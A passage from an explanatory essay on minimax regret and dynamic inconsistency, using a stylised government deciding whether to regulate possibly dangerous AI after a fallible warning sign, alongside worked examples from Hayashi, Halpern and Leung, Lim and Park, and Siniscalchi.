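The investor plans to hold the stock and sell if the price falls, which has a maximum regret of 11. Once the price falls, he can no longer sell at the original price, and he can rule out the two scenarios in which it rises first. If he holds and the price falls again, he loses 16 instead of 7, a regret of 9. If he sells and the price recovers, he has lost 7 when he could have gained 4, a regret of 11. So he abandons the plan and holds, risking a loss of 16 to avoid a certain loss of 7.

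Both the menu and the information have changed, but it is again the change in the menu that makes the investor abandon the plan. If he still counted selling at the start as a benchmark, holding would have a regret of 16 if the price fell a second time, so he would sell as planned. If he lost that benchmark before learning anything about the price, holding throughout would have a maximum regret of 9, and he would abandon the plan immediately.

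This holds more widely when regret is calculated separately for each scenario. Suppose the original menu contained every combination of later steps, and one plan had a lower maximum regret than all the others. Any change the planner might make after a warning was then already part of a rival plan on the menu, which differed from the chosen plan only in scenarios where the warning appears. The rival had a higher maximum regret, so that maximum must occur in one of those scenarios, and switching to the rival after the warning would raise the planner's maximum regret. With the benchmarks fixed, new information can therefore change the choice only between plans that tied at the start. In the three-scenario AI table, imposing controls whatever the sign shows ties with the staged plan at 40. A government that had chosen to impose controls regardless would drop them after silence, which saves 40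 and does no harm.

The arrival of information matters more if the planner averages regret over a sign's errors. Take the sign that misses 10 percent of dangerous cases and gives a false alarm in 50 percent of benign ones. After the first stage, before the government looks at the sign, the staged plan has an average regret of 3 if AI is dangerous and 20 if it is benign. Its maximum is therefore 20, against 30 for never controlling, so the government keeps the plan even though "control now" is no longer available. Then the warning appears. If the government still treats both danger and safety as possible but cannot carry the error rates forward, its maximum regrets are again 40 for controlling and 30 for doing nothing, so it abandons the plan. If "control now" were still a benchmark, the government would impose controls even after the warning. In this version, the reversal therefore takes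 both the loss of "control now" and the arrival of the warning.

New information can also be enough by itself to make the planner abandon the plan. Halpern and Leung extend the exam story so that the exam may be short or long as well as easy or hard. The student holds two sets of probabilities about the exam and gives one less weight than the other. She leaves studying on both days out of consideration from the start, so the menu does not cause the reversal. She again plans to play on the first day and study on the second. After the first day she learns whether the exam is easy or hard, and in either case she prefers to play again.

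Lim and Park give a medical example in which the same two treatments are available before and after a trial. In the trial, 550 of 1,000 patients do well on treatment A, and 99 of 100 do well on treatment B. The minimax regret rule for this kind of trial, fixed before the data arrive, multiplies each group's size by how far its success rate exceeds one half. Treatment A scores 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 and treatment B scores 100 × 0.49 = 49, so the planner is committed to A, even though almost anyone who saw the results would choose B.

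The rule protects against the cases in which a wrong choice does the most expected damage. In a trial of this size, the success rates in those cases differ by only about 2.3 percentage points, whereas the data suggest a difference of 44 points. The example is extreme, because the rule assumes that a fair coin assigns each patient, which would almost never produce groups of 1,000 and 100. But in Lim and Park's simulations with 1,000 patients, the rule and an ordinary significance test still disagreed in this way with a probability too large to ignore, particularly when success rates were close to 0 or 100 percent. Here the planner has good reason to abandon the original rule, though an inconsistency does not by itself show which of the two judgements is wrong.

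### A reversal towards more control

Recalculation can also make a government stricter than it planned to be. In another variation on the AI example, the government can speed up AI in the first stage, which costs 150 if AI is dangerous and −30 (a gain) if it is benign. A stage of experience also helps regulators target dangerous systems, so if AI is dangerous, late controls cost 20 instead of 40 and the staged plan costs 60 instead of 80. The other costs are unchanged.

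| Option | Dangerous, warning | Benign, false warning | Benign, no warning | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control now | 50 (0) | 50 (80) | 50 (80) | 80 |
| Never control | 110 (60) | 0 (30) | 0 (30) | 60 |
| Wait, then control if the warning appears | 60 (10) | 40 (70) | 0 (30) | 70 |
| Speed up now | 150 (100) | −30 (0) | −30 (0) | 100 |
| Benchmark | 50 | −30 | −30 | |

At the start, the government decides never to control AI because that plan has a maximum regret of 60, compared with 70 for the staged plan. By the time the warning appears, "control now" and "speed up now" are no longer available. Controlling AI at this point leads to a loss of 60 if AI is dangerous and 40 if it is benign, while doing nothing leads to a loss of 110 if it is dangerous and 0 if it is benign. The maximum regret is now 40 for controlling and 50 for doing nothing, so the government imposes the controls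 it had decided against.

The government changes its decision because "speed up now" is no longer an option. While it was, controlling benign AI meant losing 40 and forgoing a gain of 30, for a regret of 70. Once the chance to speed up has passed, that regret is only 40. If the government had kept "speed up now" as a benchmark, controlling would still have a maximum regret of 70, against 50 for doing nothing, and the government would have kept to its decision.

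In each of these cases, the planner loses an option that would have been the best in some scenario. Every remaining option's regret in that scenario falls, so the scenario has less influence on the choice. A government therefore gives less weight to danger once it has lost the chance of early caution, and less weight to the benefits of AI once it has lost the chance of early acceleration. If the options run from strict to lax, losing the one at either end tends to push the choice towards the other end. The staged plan is especially vulnerable to this shift because it is a compromise that looked good when both early control and no control were available, and early control is no longer available once the government starts to wait.

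### Why consistency rules out menu dependence

Combining regrets differently would not solve the problem in general. Hayashi proves that a planner who considers only the future, and whose judgements agree across stages, cannot let the choice depend on the menu. Specifically, a planner who would choose an option from a large menu must also choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. Herman Chernoff, whose objection to minimax regret led to Savage's butcher example, proposed this condition and gave an early version of the argument.

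The proof starts with a planner who would choose A from a menu of A, B and C, but B if only A and B were available. Suppose she can leave the whole decision until tomorrow. She will then choose A from the three options, so if her judgements today and tomorrow agree, A must also be the best plan today.

Now suppose she must decide today whether to take C or to keep A and B open. She can still reach the same three outcomes, so A is still the best plan today, and she turns down C to pursue it. But tomorrow only A and B remain, and she picks B. To rule out this failure in every problem, she must choose A from the smaller menu whenever she would choose it from the larger one. In the student's case, A is playing and then studying, B is playing on both days, and C is studying on both days.

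Hayashi then applies this to a broad family of regret-based rules, which includes minimax regret. The only fully consistent rules in the family maximise expected utility and update their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The proof appears to leave some freedom in the first period, which has no earlier stage to conflict with, but adding an initial stage in which the planner learns nothing removes that freedom.

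Anderson and Zachary found that regret-based rules are menu-dependent, meaning that how they rank two options can depend on which other options are available. A planner who wants regret to affect the choice, and who considers only the options still open, must therefore accept that they will abandon some staged plans partway through.

Hayashi's result assumes that the planner ignores forgone options, so it does not cover a government that keeps "control now" as a benchmark. It also concerns consistency across all possible decisions, and many individual plans remain the best choice when the planner recalculates. If second-stage harm in the AI example were 90 instead of 70, doing nothing after a warning would have a maximum regret of 50, and the government would impose controls as planned.

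### The same decision with probabilities

A government that minimises expected cost does not have this problem. Let p be the probability that AI is dangerous given that the warning has appeared. After the warning:

- controlling costs 80p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 40p on average
- leaving AI uncontrolled costs 110p on average

Controlling is cheaper when 70p is greater than 40, that is, when p is above 4/7, or about 57 percent.

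Before the first stage, the government compares the staged plan with never controlling. The two plans cost the same unless the warning appears. If the warning has probability w, the staged plan's expected cost minus that of never controlling is w(40 − 70p). This is negative when p is above 4/7, so the threshold is the same at both stages. The forgone option cannot affect the threshold, because benchmarks do not change the choice of a planner who averages over scenarios.

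For example, suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or benign, and the warning always appears if it is dangerous but only a quarter of the time if it is benign. At the start, the expected cost is 50 for controlling now, 55 for never controlling and 45 for the staged plan, so the government waits. If the warning appears, the probability of danger rises from 50 to 80 percent. The expected cost is then 72 for controlling and 88 for doing nothing, so the government carries out the plan.

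Such a government could still change its mind if it came to distrust the sign or revised its estimate of the harm, but not merely because early control was no longer possible. With two options and two scenarios, minimax regret again leads to the same choice as minimizing expected cost at even odds. After the warning, the naive government therefore acts as if the probability of danger were 50 percent, and it doesn't impose controls because they would need a probability of at least 57 percent to be justified. It would make the same choice however reliable the sign was, as long as a false warning remained possible.

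## What a warning sign can teach a planner who uses no probabilities

The naive government left AI uncontrolled after the warning, and a more reliable sign would not have changed its choice. Without probabilities, the government can only include a scenario or exclude it, so evidence affects the calculation only by ruling a scenario out. A warning that is more likely when AI is dangerous, but still possible when AI is benign, rules out neither scenario.

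In the three-scenario table, the government learns about danger only when the warning sign doesn't appear, which rules danger out. If the sign can also fail to appear when there is danger, the government learns nothing about danger from its absence either.

*Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski 2019) explains more generally that a real sample of data may be informative but does not rule out any possible state of the world. An unlimited supply of data, which economists assume when they study what data could reveal in principle, would rule out some.

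### Updating every probability at once

A prior is the probability someone gives each scenario before seeing the evidence. Minimax regret amounts to considering every possible prior and guarding against the one with the highest expected regret, since an average of regrets cannot exceed the largest of them. So the government could try to learn by applying Bayes' rule to each prior.

For the sign that misses 10 percent of dangerous cases and gives a false alarm in 50 percent of benign ones, a warning is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is benign. By Bayes' rule, a warning therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 1.8.

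| Probability of danger before the warning | Probability after it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 64.3% |
| 90% | 94.2% |
| 100% | 100% |

The warning raises the estimate of any adviser who put the probability of danger strictly between 0 and 100 percent. But the government began with every probability from 0 to 100 percent, and that range is unchanged. An adviser who now puts the danger at 1 percent put it at 0.56 percent before the warning. Ten independent warnings would multiply the odds by about 357, but an adviser who started at 0.003 percent would still be at only about 1 percent. The maximum expected regrets therefore remain 40 for controlling and 30 for doing nothing.

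Lim and Park note that this happens with any data that every state of the world could have produced. If some state could not have produced the data, Bayes' rule is undefined for a person who was certain of that state. The usual remedy is to discard that person's prior, which amounts to ruling the state out.

Halpern and Leung describe a similar failure with a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 25 and 75 percent. The planner holds a set of probability distributions, one for each possible chance, and flips the coin 100 times. If it lands heads 75 times, that result is more than 10^23 times as likely under a 75 percent chance of heads as under a 25 percent chance. But within each distribution the chance of heads is fixed and the flips are independent, so the forecast for the next flip stays the same. After 100 flips the planner still thinks the chance could be anything from 25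 to 75 percent.

Starting from slightly less than total ignorance makes learning possible, but not from a fallible test. The statistician Peter Walley, who proved that total ignorance survives any amount of data, proposed "near-ignorance" as an alternative. A nearly ignorant doctor has no view on whether the next patient is ill, but has some beliefs about the share of ill people in the population, and can learn by observing patients' health directly. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) shows that the doctor stops learning if she sees only the results of a fallible test. The set of priors always includes some that make it almost certain that nobody is ill, and under these every positive result can be explained as an error. This holds however small the error rates are, provided they are not zero.

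For one widely used set of near-ignorant priors, Piatti and colleagues work out what learning requires. In the case of a medical test, the highest probability of illness stays at 100 percent until the test gives a result that ill people could never produce, and the lowest stays at zero until it gives one that healthy people could never produce. By that standard, a warning sign would have to be something that benign AI could never set off. Few signs could qualify, and Piatti and colleagues suggest starting from stronger beliefs instead.

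### A limited range of probabilities

Suppose the government's advisers cannot agree on the probability of danger but all put it between 20 and 60 percent. After a warning, they update every probability in that range. If q is the updated probability of danger, the expected regret is 40(1 − q) for controlling and 30q for doing nothing, counting only the options still open. The government compares the highest expected regret of each option across the updated range. The table includes the sign that never misses danger and gives a false alarm in a quarter of benign cases.

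| Sign | Range after a warning | Maximum expected regret, controlling | Maximum expected regret, doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 10%, false alarms 50% | 31% to 73% | 27.6 | 21.9 |
| Misses 0%, false alarms 25% | 50% to 86% | 20.0 | 25.7 |

The government ignores a warning from the weaker sign and acts on one from the stronger sign, so reliability matters again.

This approach requires a judgement about where the range ends. If the advisers' views had run from 5 to 95 percent, even the stronger sign would have left a range of 17 to 99 percent, and the government would have done nothing. One adviser with an extreme view can therefore cancel the effect of a good warning. Halpern and Leung also object to the sharp boundary, because it is hard to justify giving full consideration to a probability just inside the range and none to one just outside.

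The method also requires priors that leave room for doubt. If the set contained only two priors, one giving danger a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0, a warning would not change it, just as heads does not change the coin-flipper's set.

### Weights that change with the evidence

Halpern and Leung propose giving each hypothesis a weight between 0 and 1. The planner multiplies an option's expected regret under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's weight, and chooses the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. When evidence arrives, the planner updates the probabilities within each hypothesis by Bayes' rule and then changes the weights in two steps:

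1. Multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the evidence.
2. Divide all the results by the largest, so that the leading hypothesis has a weight of 1.

Suppose the government gives danger and safety equal starting weights, and the weaker sign then produces a warning.

| Hypothesis | Starting weight | Probability of a warning | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9/0.9 = 1 |
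| AI is benign | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 |

After the warning, controlling AI has a weighted regret of 40 × 0.56, or about 22, and doing nothing has a weighted regret of 30 × 1, or 30. The government therefore imposes controls, as the staged plan prescribes, even though it has left "control now" out of the calculation. Without the warning, the weights would have been 0.2 for danger and 1 for safety. Controlling AI would have had a weighted regret of 40 and doing nothing a weighted regret of 6, so the government would have left AI uncontrolled, which also follows the staged plan.

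The government's choice depends heavily on the starting weights. With two hypotheses and two options, equal weights lead to the same choice as a 50% probability of danger before the warning. If the government had started danger at a weight of 0.5, the warning would have raised it only to 0.9. Doing nothing would then have had a weighted regret of 27, against 40 for controlling, and the government would have abandoned the plan. A government that could not agree on a probability may find it just as hard to agree on a weight.

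With more options, weights and probabilities can lead to different choices. In Halpern and Leung's main example, a robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs and breaks either one or ten of them. The customer will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The regrets are:

| Option | Regret if one is broken | Regret if ten are broken |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 10,000 |
| Go back for new cupcakes | 10,000 | 0 |
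| Open the box and check | 4,999 | 4,999 |

With equal weights, the robot would check. A passer-by then reports truthfully that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. The probability of this is 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight on ten broken cupcakes falls to about 0.39. The maximum weighted regret of continuing is now about 3,900, and the robot continues without checking. It would skip the check only after hearing that at least 74 cupcakes were intact. A robot that began with even odds and maximised expected utility would skip it after hearing of one intact cupcake.

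As evidence builds up, the starting weights matter less. If every possible chance of heads starts with a weight of 1 and the coin lands heads 75 times in 100 flips, a chance of 75 percent keeps its weight of 1. The weight on a chance of 70 percent falls to about 0.54, and the weight on a chance of 50 percent falls to about 0.000002. With enough flips, almost all the weight is close to the true value, and the planner behaves like someone who maximises expected utility.

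This works only if the process behind the observations is stable. Halpern and Leung warn against using the method if someone might swap the coin between flips. This condition is hard to meet for AI, because a sign's error rates on one generation of systems may not carry over to the next. Weights also don't prevent every reversal, since the student who learned whether her exam was easy or hard reversed her plan even though she was using them.

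Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider suggested a simpler version, in which the planner drops any hypothesis whose likelihood relative to the best-supported one does not exceed a threshold. After the weaker sign gives a warning, the hypothesis of safety has a relative likelihood of 0.56. If the threshold is 0.6, the government drops that hypothesis and imposes controls. If it is 0.5, the government keeps both hypotheses and does nothing. The policy here therefore depends on the threshold, which Halpern and Leung consider somewhat arbitrary.

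### Acting as if the truth lies in an estimated set

Researchers often report an estimate, and policymakers then choose whatever would be best if the estimate were correct. Manski calls this "as-if optimization". He describes an extension in which researchers report a set of possible states instead of a single one, and the planner applies minimax regret as if the truth must lie in that set. The planner then ignores all other states, even though the data have not strictly ruled them out.

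A confidence set is one way to choose the states. Researchers construct it so that, whatever the true state, the set will contain it with at least a stated probability, called the coverage. For the weaker sign, the smallest suitable sets are:

- with 90 percent coverage, "dangerous or benign" after a warning and "benign" after silence
- with 50 percent coverage, "dangerous" after a warning and "benign" after silence

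At 90 percent, the government still considers both possibilities after a warning, so it does nothing. At 50 percent, it treats AI as dangerous and imposes controls.

Manski argues that planners should judge any such procedure by how well its decisions turn out across every state they think possible, including those the estimated set leaves out. Measured against the original menu, the 90 percent version never imposes controls and has a maximum regret of 60, even though it sounds more careful. The 50 percent version reproduces the staged plan, whose average regret is 33 if AI is dangerous and 20 if it is benign. Manski expects planners who use confidence sets for decisions to do better if they stop fixing the coverage in advance. They must then choose it with the losses in mind, which policymakers may find harder to defend than a conventional 90 or 95 percent.

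### When the data make a fixed rule absurd

The government could also avoid updating altogether by choosing a rule in advance, with the sign's errors averaged in, and simply following it.

Minimax regret may not produce a single answer. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies policy choices where even unlimited data of the available kind would leave the best option uncertain. In a broad class of these problems, a planner who guards against the worst outcome does best to ignore the data. Minimax regret allows the planner to respond to the data, but when the remaining uncertainty is severe, infinitely many rules tie for the smallest maximum regret, and all of them sometimes randomize the choice of policy.

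Even a minimax regret rule that gives a single clear answer has an implicit prior. To find such a rule, mathematicians often imagine a game in which the planner chooses a rule and an opponent chooses a prior to make the planner's expected regret as large as possible. If the game has an equilibrium, the opponent's choice is called a least favourable prior, and the minimax regret rule is the best response to it. Lim and Park prove that once the data arrive, a planner who follows the rule acts like someone who started with the least favourable prior and updated it by Bayes' rule.

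That prior need not reflect anyone's beliefs. It depends on the decision problem and the available rules, and the data may make it look absurd. The trial of 1,100 patients in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples* (Stoye 2009) shows how bad the resulting choice can be: the rule selects treatment A, with 55 percent success, over treatment B, with 99 percent.

Lim and Park show that every least favourable prior for this problem assigns probability one to the two success rates differing by exactly the same amount, about 2.3 percentage points. Expected regret is the chance of a wrong choice multiplied by the loss it causes. It is small when the difference is much larger, because the rule almost never chooses wrongly, and when the difference is much smaller, because a mistake hardly matters. It is largest at 2.3 points, where the rule is wrong roughly 23 percent of the time.

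If a prior gives probability 1 to one size for the difference between two treatments, no data can change that. The observed difference here is 44 points, more than 20 times its standard error, but the updated prior still puts all its probability on a difference of 2.3 points, in one direction or the other. A doctor who gives the next patient treatment A is acting on that belief.

A second example from Lim and Park is closer to the problem of reading a warning. A government is considering a policy and has two studies from other populations, one of which resembles its own more closely. Under certain conditions, a government that follows minimax regret ignores the less similar study completely. Suppose the closer study finds an effect of −0.05, well within its margin of error. The other finds an effect of 5, and the true effect in the government's own population can differ from the effect in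 that study's population by at most 2. Subtracting 2 for that difference and 1.96 for sampling error still leaves an effect above 1, but the rule rejects the policy because the closer study's estimate is below zero.

Milder versions occur in real data. Lim and Park reanalyse an experiment in which researchers told some Saudi men how many other men supported women working outside the home, and then offered to sign up the wives of all the men for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men given the information accepted the offer, compared with 1 of the 16 not given it. The difference is significant at the 5 percent level in a standard test, but a planner following the minimax regret rule would withhold the information. The same kind of conflict appears in 17 other subgroups, though in nearly all of them the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. A planner following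 an as-if rule that uses a confidence set for the effect would provide the information in all 18.

These conflicts do not make minimax regret a poor guide to treatment in general. Stoye finds that it often nearly matches simply choosing whichever treatment did better in the trial, and differs substantially only in small samples and certain designs. The 18 subgroups overlap, and many have far more men in one arm of the experiment than in the other. Lim and Park find that, across all the subgroups, the rule and the test disagree mostly because the test is too cautious.

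Still, the trial of A and B shows that following a plan is not always better than departing from it. A government that had bound itself to a staged plan could face the same problem. Lim and Park suggest asking what a planner would have to believe for the planned step to be right, and whether anyone could reasonably believe that after seeing the data.

In the AI example, imposing controls after the warning is right if the probability of danger is by then above 57 percent. With the weaker sign, this requires a probability above about 43 percent before the warning, which a reasonable person could believe. If inspectors later traced the warning to a fault in the monitoring equipment, the belief that justified controls would be much harder to hold, and the government should then leave AI uncontrolled. The naive government had no such finding when it abandoned the plan.

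## Ways to keep a staged plan consistent, and what each costs

Faulty monitoring equipment would have been a good reason to abandon the staged plan. The naive government abandoned it only because early control was no longer available. Every way of preventing this has a price, because three plausible claims conflict:

- Menu dependence: how good an option is depends on what else the planner could choose.
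- Ignoring the past: only options that are still open belong on the menu.
- Consistency: a plan that was best at the start is still best when the time comes to carry it out.

Hayashi's proof means that no planner can satisfy all three in every decision. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Siniscalchi, 2009) describes a similar conflict for ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets with unknown odds. A theorist can fully keep any two of these, but not all three: freedom in how people respond to unknown odds, ignoring the past, and consistency.

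### The case for each claim

Hayashi gives a reason for menu dependence, which can look like a defect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government can take any share of a project that will either gain 90 or lose 10. If it minimises the worst loss, it invests nothing, even though the possible loss is small. Under minimax regret it takes a 90 percent share, and either misses a gain of 9 or loses 9. If the project doubles in size, staying out could forgo twice the gain, so the government doubles its investment. Nehring argues more generally that robust choice inherently depends on context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

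The economist Peter Hammond made the best-known case for ignoring the past. He argued that people should judge an act by its consequences, and an option that closed last year is not a consequence of anything they can do today. If the past does matter, for example because the government would be breaking a promise, the harm from breaking it belongs in the table.

Halpern and Leung report that the economist Mark Machina describes this view as "snipping" the decision tree at the present point and throwing the rest away. Machina replied to Hammond that snipping suits only people who already maximise expected utility. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than choose a child herself. The coin favours her daughter. If the mother ignored the past, she would face her original choice again and have to keep tossing the coin forever. Instead, she gives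 her daughter the treat because her son has had his chance.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice, in which a planner treats having adopted a plan as a reason to carry it out. He argued on practical grounds that such a planner does better, by its own standards, than one that must avoid good plans because it might abandon them later.

### Three planners in the AI example

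The AI example shows how large the difference can be. A sophisticated government works backwards and knows that it will do nothing after a warning and will have no reason to impose controls if no warning comes. Waiting therefore amounts to never controlling AI, so the government compares 60 for never controlling with 50 for controlling now.

| Planner | What it does | Cost if dangerous, warning | Cost if benign, false warning | Cost if benign, no warning | Maximum regret |
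|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Waits, then never acts | 110 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Sophisticated | Controls now | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Committed | Waits, then acts on the warning | 80 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The ability to commit is worth 10 here, the difference between 50 and 40, and the same for any second-stage harm H between 60 and 80. If H is between 50 and 60, the sophisticated government would choose never to control AI, and commitment would be worth H − 50.

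A sophisticated government plans around its inconsistency without removing it. Hayashi notes that the method requires no unity between a planner's present and future selves, who might as well be different people. In government, different people often do make the earlier and later decisions. The sophisticated government controls AI early because it expects its successor not to control it later, so it never uses the warning sign. If AI is benign and no warning would have appeared, it loses 50 that a committed government would have kept.

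A naive government can do worse than the table shows. Suppose monitoring for the sign costs 2. The staged plan then has a maximum regret of 42, which is still the lowest at the start, so the government pays for monitoring and later ignores what it finds. Its costs are 112, 2 and 2, which is worse in every scenario than neither monitoring nor ever controlling AI.

### Is inconsistency a fault?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, use dynamic problems of this kind to argue against theories that treat a dislike of unknown odds as rational. They start from Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which in the version Siniscalchi discusses contains 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Ellsberg argued that a reasonable person may prefer a bet on black to one on red, but also prefer a bet on "red or yellow" to one on "black or yellow". No assignment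 of probabilities to the colors fits both preferences, because adding yellow to each bet should not change which is more likely to win.

Suppose a cautious person, who judges each bet by its worst possible odds, plans to bet that a ball is red or yellow. Before she places the bet, someone tells her that the ball is not yellow. The chance of red could now be anything from zero to two thirds, and the chance of black anything from one third to one, so she switches to black. If she foresees this, she will prefer not to hear the news, even though it is free. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider it absurd to avoid information in this way.

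Siniscalchi replies that if the person hears the news, she gains information but loses the ability to hold herself to her original bet. Information still has value for her, but she gives it up so that she can keep to that bet. The sophisticated government makes a similar trade when it controls AI before the sign can appear.

Keeping to the plan creates a different problem, because it can let sunk costs affect later decisions. In another example from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, a person can pay beforehand to receive more if the ball is yellow. The ball turns out not to be yellow, so the payment has no bearing on the remaining choice between black and red. Yet someone with Ellsberg's preferences who follows her plan will pick red if she paid and black if she did not. Similarly, a government that still counts "control now" as a benchmark imposes controls that it would not impose if early control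 had never been possible.

Siniscalchi shares some of these misgivings about letting the past matter, but his main reply is that "there is no fundamental canon of rationality" that should make everyone uneasy about such behaviour. He argues that if someone has thought about her inconsistent preferences and still holds them, critics are only stating their own preferences.

In a working version of *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that they are not commenting on Savage's minimax regret. Their examples therefore do not settle whether a regret-minimising government is irrational, though it faces the same trade-offs. Both sides, however, reject naive planning because it can lead to a result that is worse whatever happens, as it did when the naive government paid for monitoring. A government therefore has good reason to address inconsistency, even if inconsistency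 is not a fault in itself.

### Binding the government

The most direct remedy is to make the later step hard to avoid. The government could, for example, set a penalty x for failing to impose controls after a warning. Suppose x is below 40. After the warning, doing nothing has a regret of 30 + x if AI is dangerous. Imposing controls has a regret of 40 − x if AI is benign, because it avoids the penalty. The second regret is smaller if x is above 5, so the government then imposes controls. It never pays the penalty if it follows the plan, so the plan's maximum regret is still 40.

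A moderate penalty also leaves some room for judgement. If later evidence proved that AI was benign, a government facing a penalty of 10 would accept it rather than lose 40 by imposing controls. A penalty above 40 would force it to impose controls that it knew to be useless. Binding commitment therefore limits a government's freedom to respond to unforeseen developments, such as the discovery that the monitoring equipment was faulty. A penalty also does nothing if a later government can easily repeal it.

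How early the government must bind itself depends on how it treats the sign's errors. If it treats each error as a separate scenario, losing the option to "control now" is enough to make it abandon the plan, so it must bind itself before the first stage ends. If it averages over known error rates, it may still favour the plan until it sees the warning. With the sign that misses 10 percent of dangerous cases and gives a false alarm in 50 percent of benign ones, the government could wait until just before it looks at the sign to instruct an agency to act automatically on the result.

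McClennen's resolute planner needs no penalty for abandoning the plan in order to keep to it. But resolve is a weaker basis for public policy than for a personal plan, because a new government may see no reason to honour a resolution it never made.

### Keeping forgone options as benchmarks

The government can also keep measuring regret against "control now" after that option has closed. Controlling AI after the warning then has a maximum regret of 40, compared with 60 for doing nothing, so the government follows its plan. Unlike a penalty, this only requires its analysts to change how they calculate regret.

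With the benchmarks fixed and no probabilities, recalculating after a sign can never raise the plan's maximum regret as judged at the start. Suppose that each scenario specifies which sign will appear, and let M be the plan's maximum regret. The proof is short:

1. When a sign appears, the planner considers the scenarios that fit it and chooses the next steps with the smallest maximum regret in those scenarios.
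2. Continuing as planned is one of the choices, and its regret in those scenarios is at most M. The steps that the planner chooses therefore also have a regret of at most M there.
3. In all other scenarios the sign does not appear, so the planner's actions and regrets are the same as before, and those regrets are also at most M.

The revised plan's maximum regret is therefore at most M, and the same reasoning applies at every later sign. The planner may still change course, but doing so does not make the plan worse by the original test.

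The drawback is that the past affects decisions about the future. The government must also decide how long an old option should count. Halpern and Leung suggest weighting forgone options so that recent ones count for more than distant ones. If "control now" has a weight of v, the regret of doing nothing measured against it falls from 60 to 60v, so the government carries out the plan only if v is above two thirds. If the weight fell each year, a government whose warning came late enough would abandon the plan.

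### Restricting the set of probabilities

The proof does not cover a planner who holds a set of probabilities and updates each one. The student in Halpern and Leung's example reversed her plan even though the benchmarks had not changed, and a government can do the same.

Suppose all the advisers put the probability of danger at 40 percent but disagree about what a rise in reported incidents would mean. One believes reports will rise only if AI is dangerous. Another believes they will rise only if AI is benign, because developers of safe systems report more openly. The government takes both views seriously and keeps its original benchmarks. Late controls then have a regret of 30 if AI is dangerous and 40 if it is benign, while never imposing controls has regrets of 60 and 0.

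| Plan | Highest expected regret at the start | Highest expected regret after either sign |
|---|---|---|
| Control now | 30 | – |
| Never control | 24 | 60 |
| Control in the second stage whatever the sign shows | 36 | 40 |
| Control in the second stage only if reports rise | 48 | – |

At the start, the government plans never to control AI. If reports then rise, one adviser becomes certain of danger and the other becomes certain of safety. If reports do not rise, the advisers swap positions. In both cases the maximum regret is 40 for controls and 60 for doing nothing, so the government imposes controls. It therefore knows in advance that it will abandon its plan. Both advisers calculate that this raises its expected regret from 24 to 36.

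A condition called rectangularity prevents this. Roughly, the planner's set of probabilities must contain every combination of one member's forecast of the sign, another's beliefs after a warning and a third's beliefs after silence. In the example, for each sign, some adviser is certain of danger after seeing it. The government would therefore have to consider the possibility that AI is certainly dangerous whatever the sign shows, and likewise that it is certainly benign. With this larger set, the lowest maximum regret at the start is 40, from controlling AI in the second stage regardless of the sign, and the government would follow that plan through.

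Including every combination of the advisers' probabilities makes the plan consistent, but it disregards the one thing they agreed on, the 40 percent probability of danger. Halpern and Leung observe that this condition, called rectangularity, often fails in practice. Their weighted version of minimax regret needs a similar condition, and the planner must also keep measuring regret against every original option. A planner with no probabilities avoids the problem because total ignorance already includes every combination.

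### Putting probabilities on the sign, or on danger

Lim and Park propose a rule for a planner who can assign probabilities to what they will observe but not to the underlying state of the world. In their example, an economist evaluating cash transfers may know from experience what results such studies tend to produce, but be unable to assign probabilities to every possible pattern of effects.

For each possible observation, the planner states in advance which beliefs it will then consider, and calculates the highest expected regret of each action over those beliefs. It then chooses the complete plan whose prescribed actions have the lowest average of these regrets, weighted by the probability of each observation. Because the planner will judge actions by the same regrets later, the best plan prescribes the action that it will still prefer when the data arrive.

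Lim and Park consider a single action taken after the data. In the AI example the government must also decide whether to wait, and here the probability of a warning matters. Take the advisers who put the danger between 20 and 60 percent, and the sign that never misses danger and gives a false alarm in a quarter of benign cases. After a warning, the danger is between 50 and 86 percent. If the government keeps its original benchmarks, the highest expected regrets are:

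| Plan | After a warning | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Control now | 25 | 50 |
| Wait, then control if the warning appears | 35 | 0 |
| Never control | 51 | 0 |

If w is the probability of a warning, controlling now scores 25w + 50(1 − w) and the staged plan scores 35w. The government should wait if w is below about 83 percent. The advisers' views imply a figure between 40 and 70 percent, so they can agree to wait and to act on a warning without agreeing on the probability of danger. They still have to agree on the probability of a warning, or at least on an upper limit, and they may have little experience with a new kind of sign to guide them.

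A government that is consistent in this way may still ignore the warning. If it expects that after a warning it will consider every probability of danger and compare only the options still open, then under the rule, it plans from the start not to act on the warning. The plan is then consistent because it matches what the naive government would have done.

Expected utility requires more, because the government must settle on a single probability of danger. It can then ignore the past and still keep its plans. Siniscalchi explains that these two properties together amount to Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that when two options have the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. Minimax regret violates this principle, so a government that adopts expected utility must give up guarding against its largest regret. Its members must also agree on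 whether the probability of danger after a warning is above 57 percent.

### Repeating the calculation on purpose

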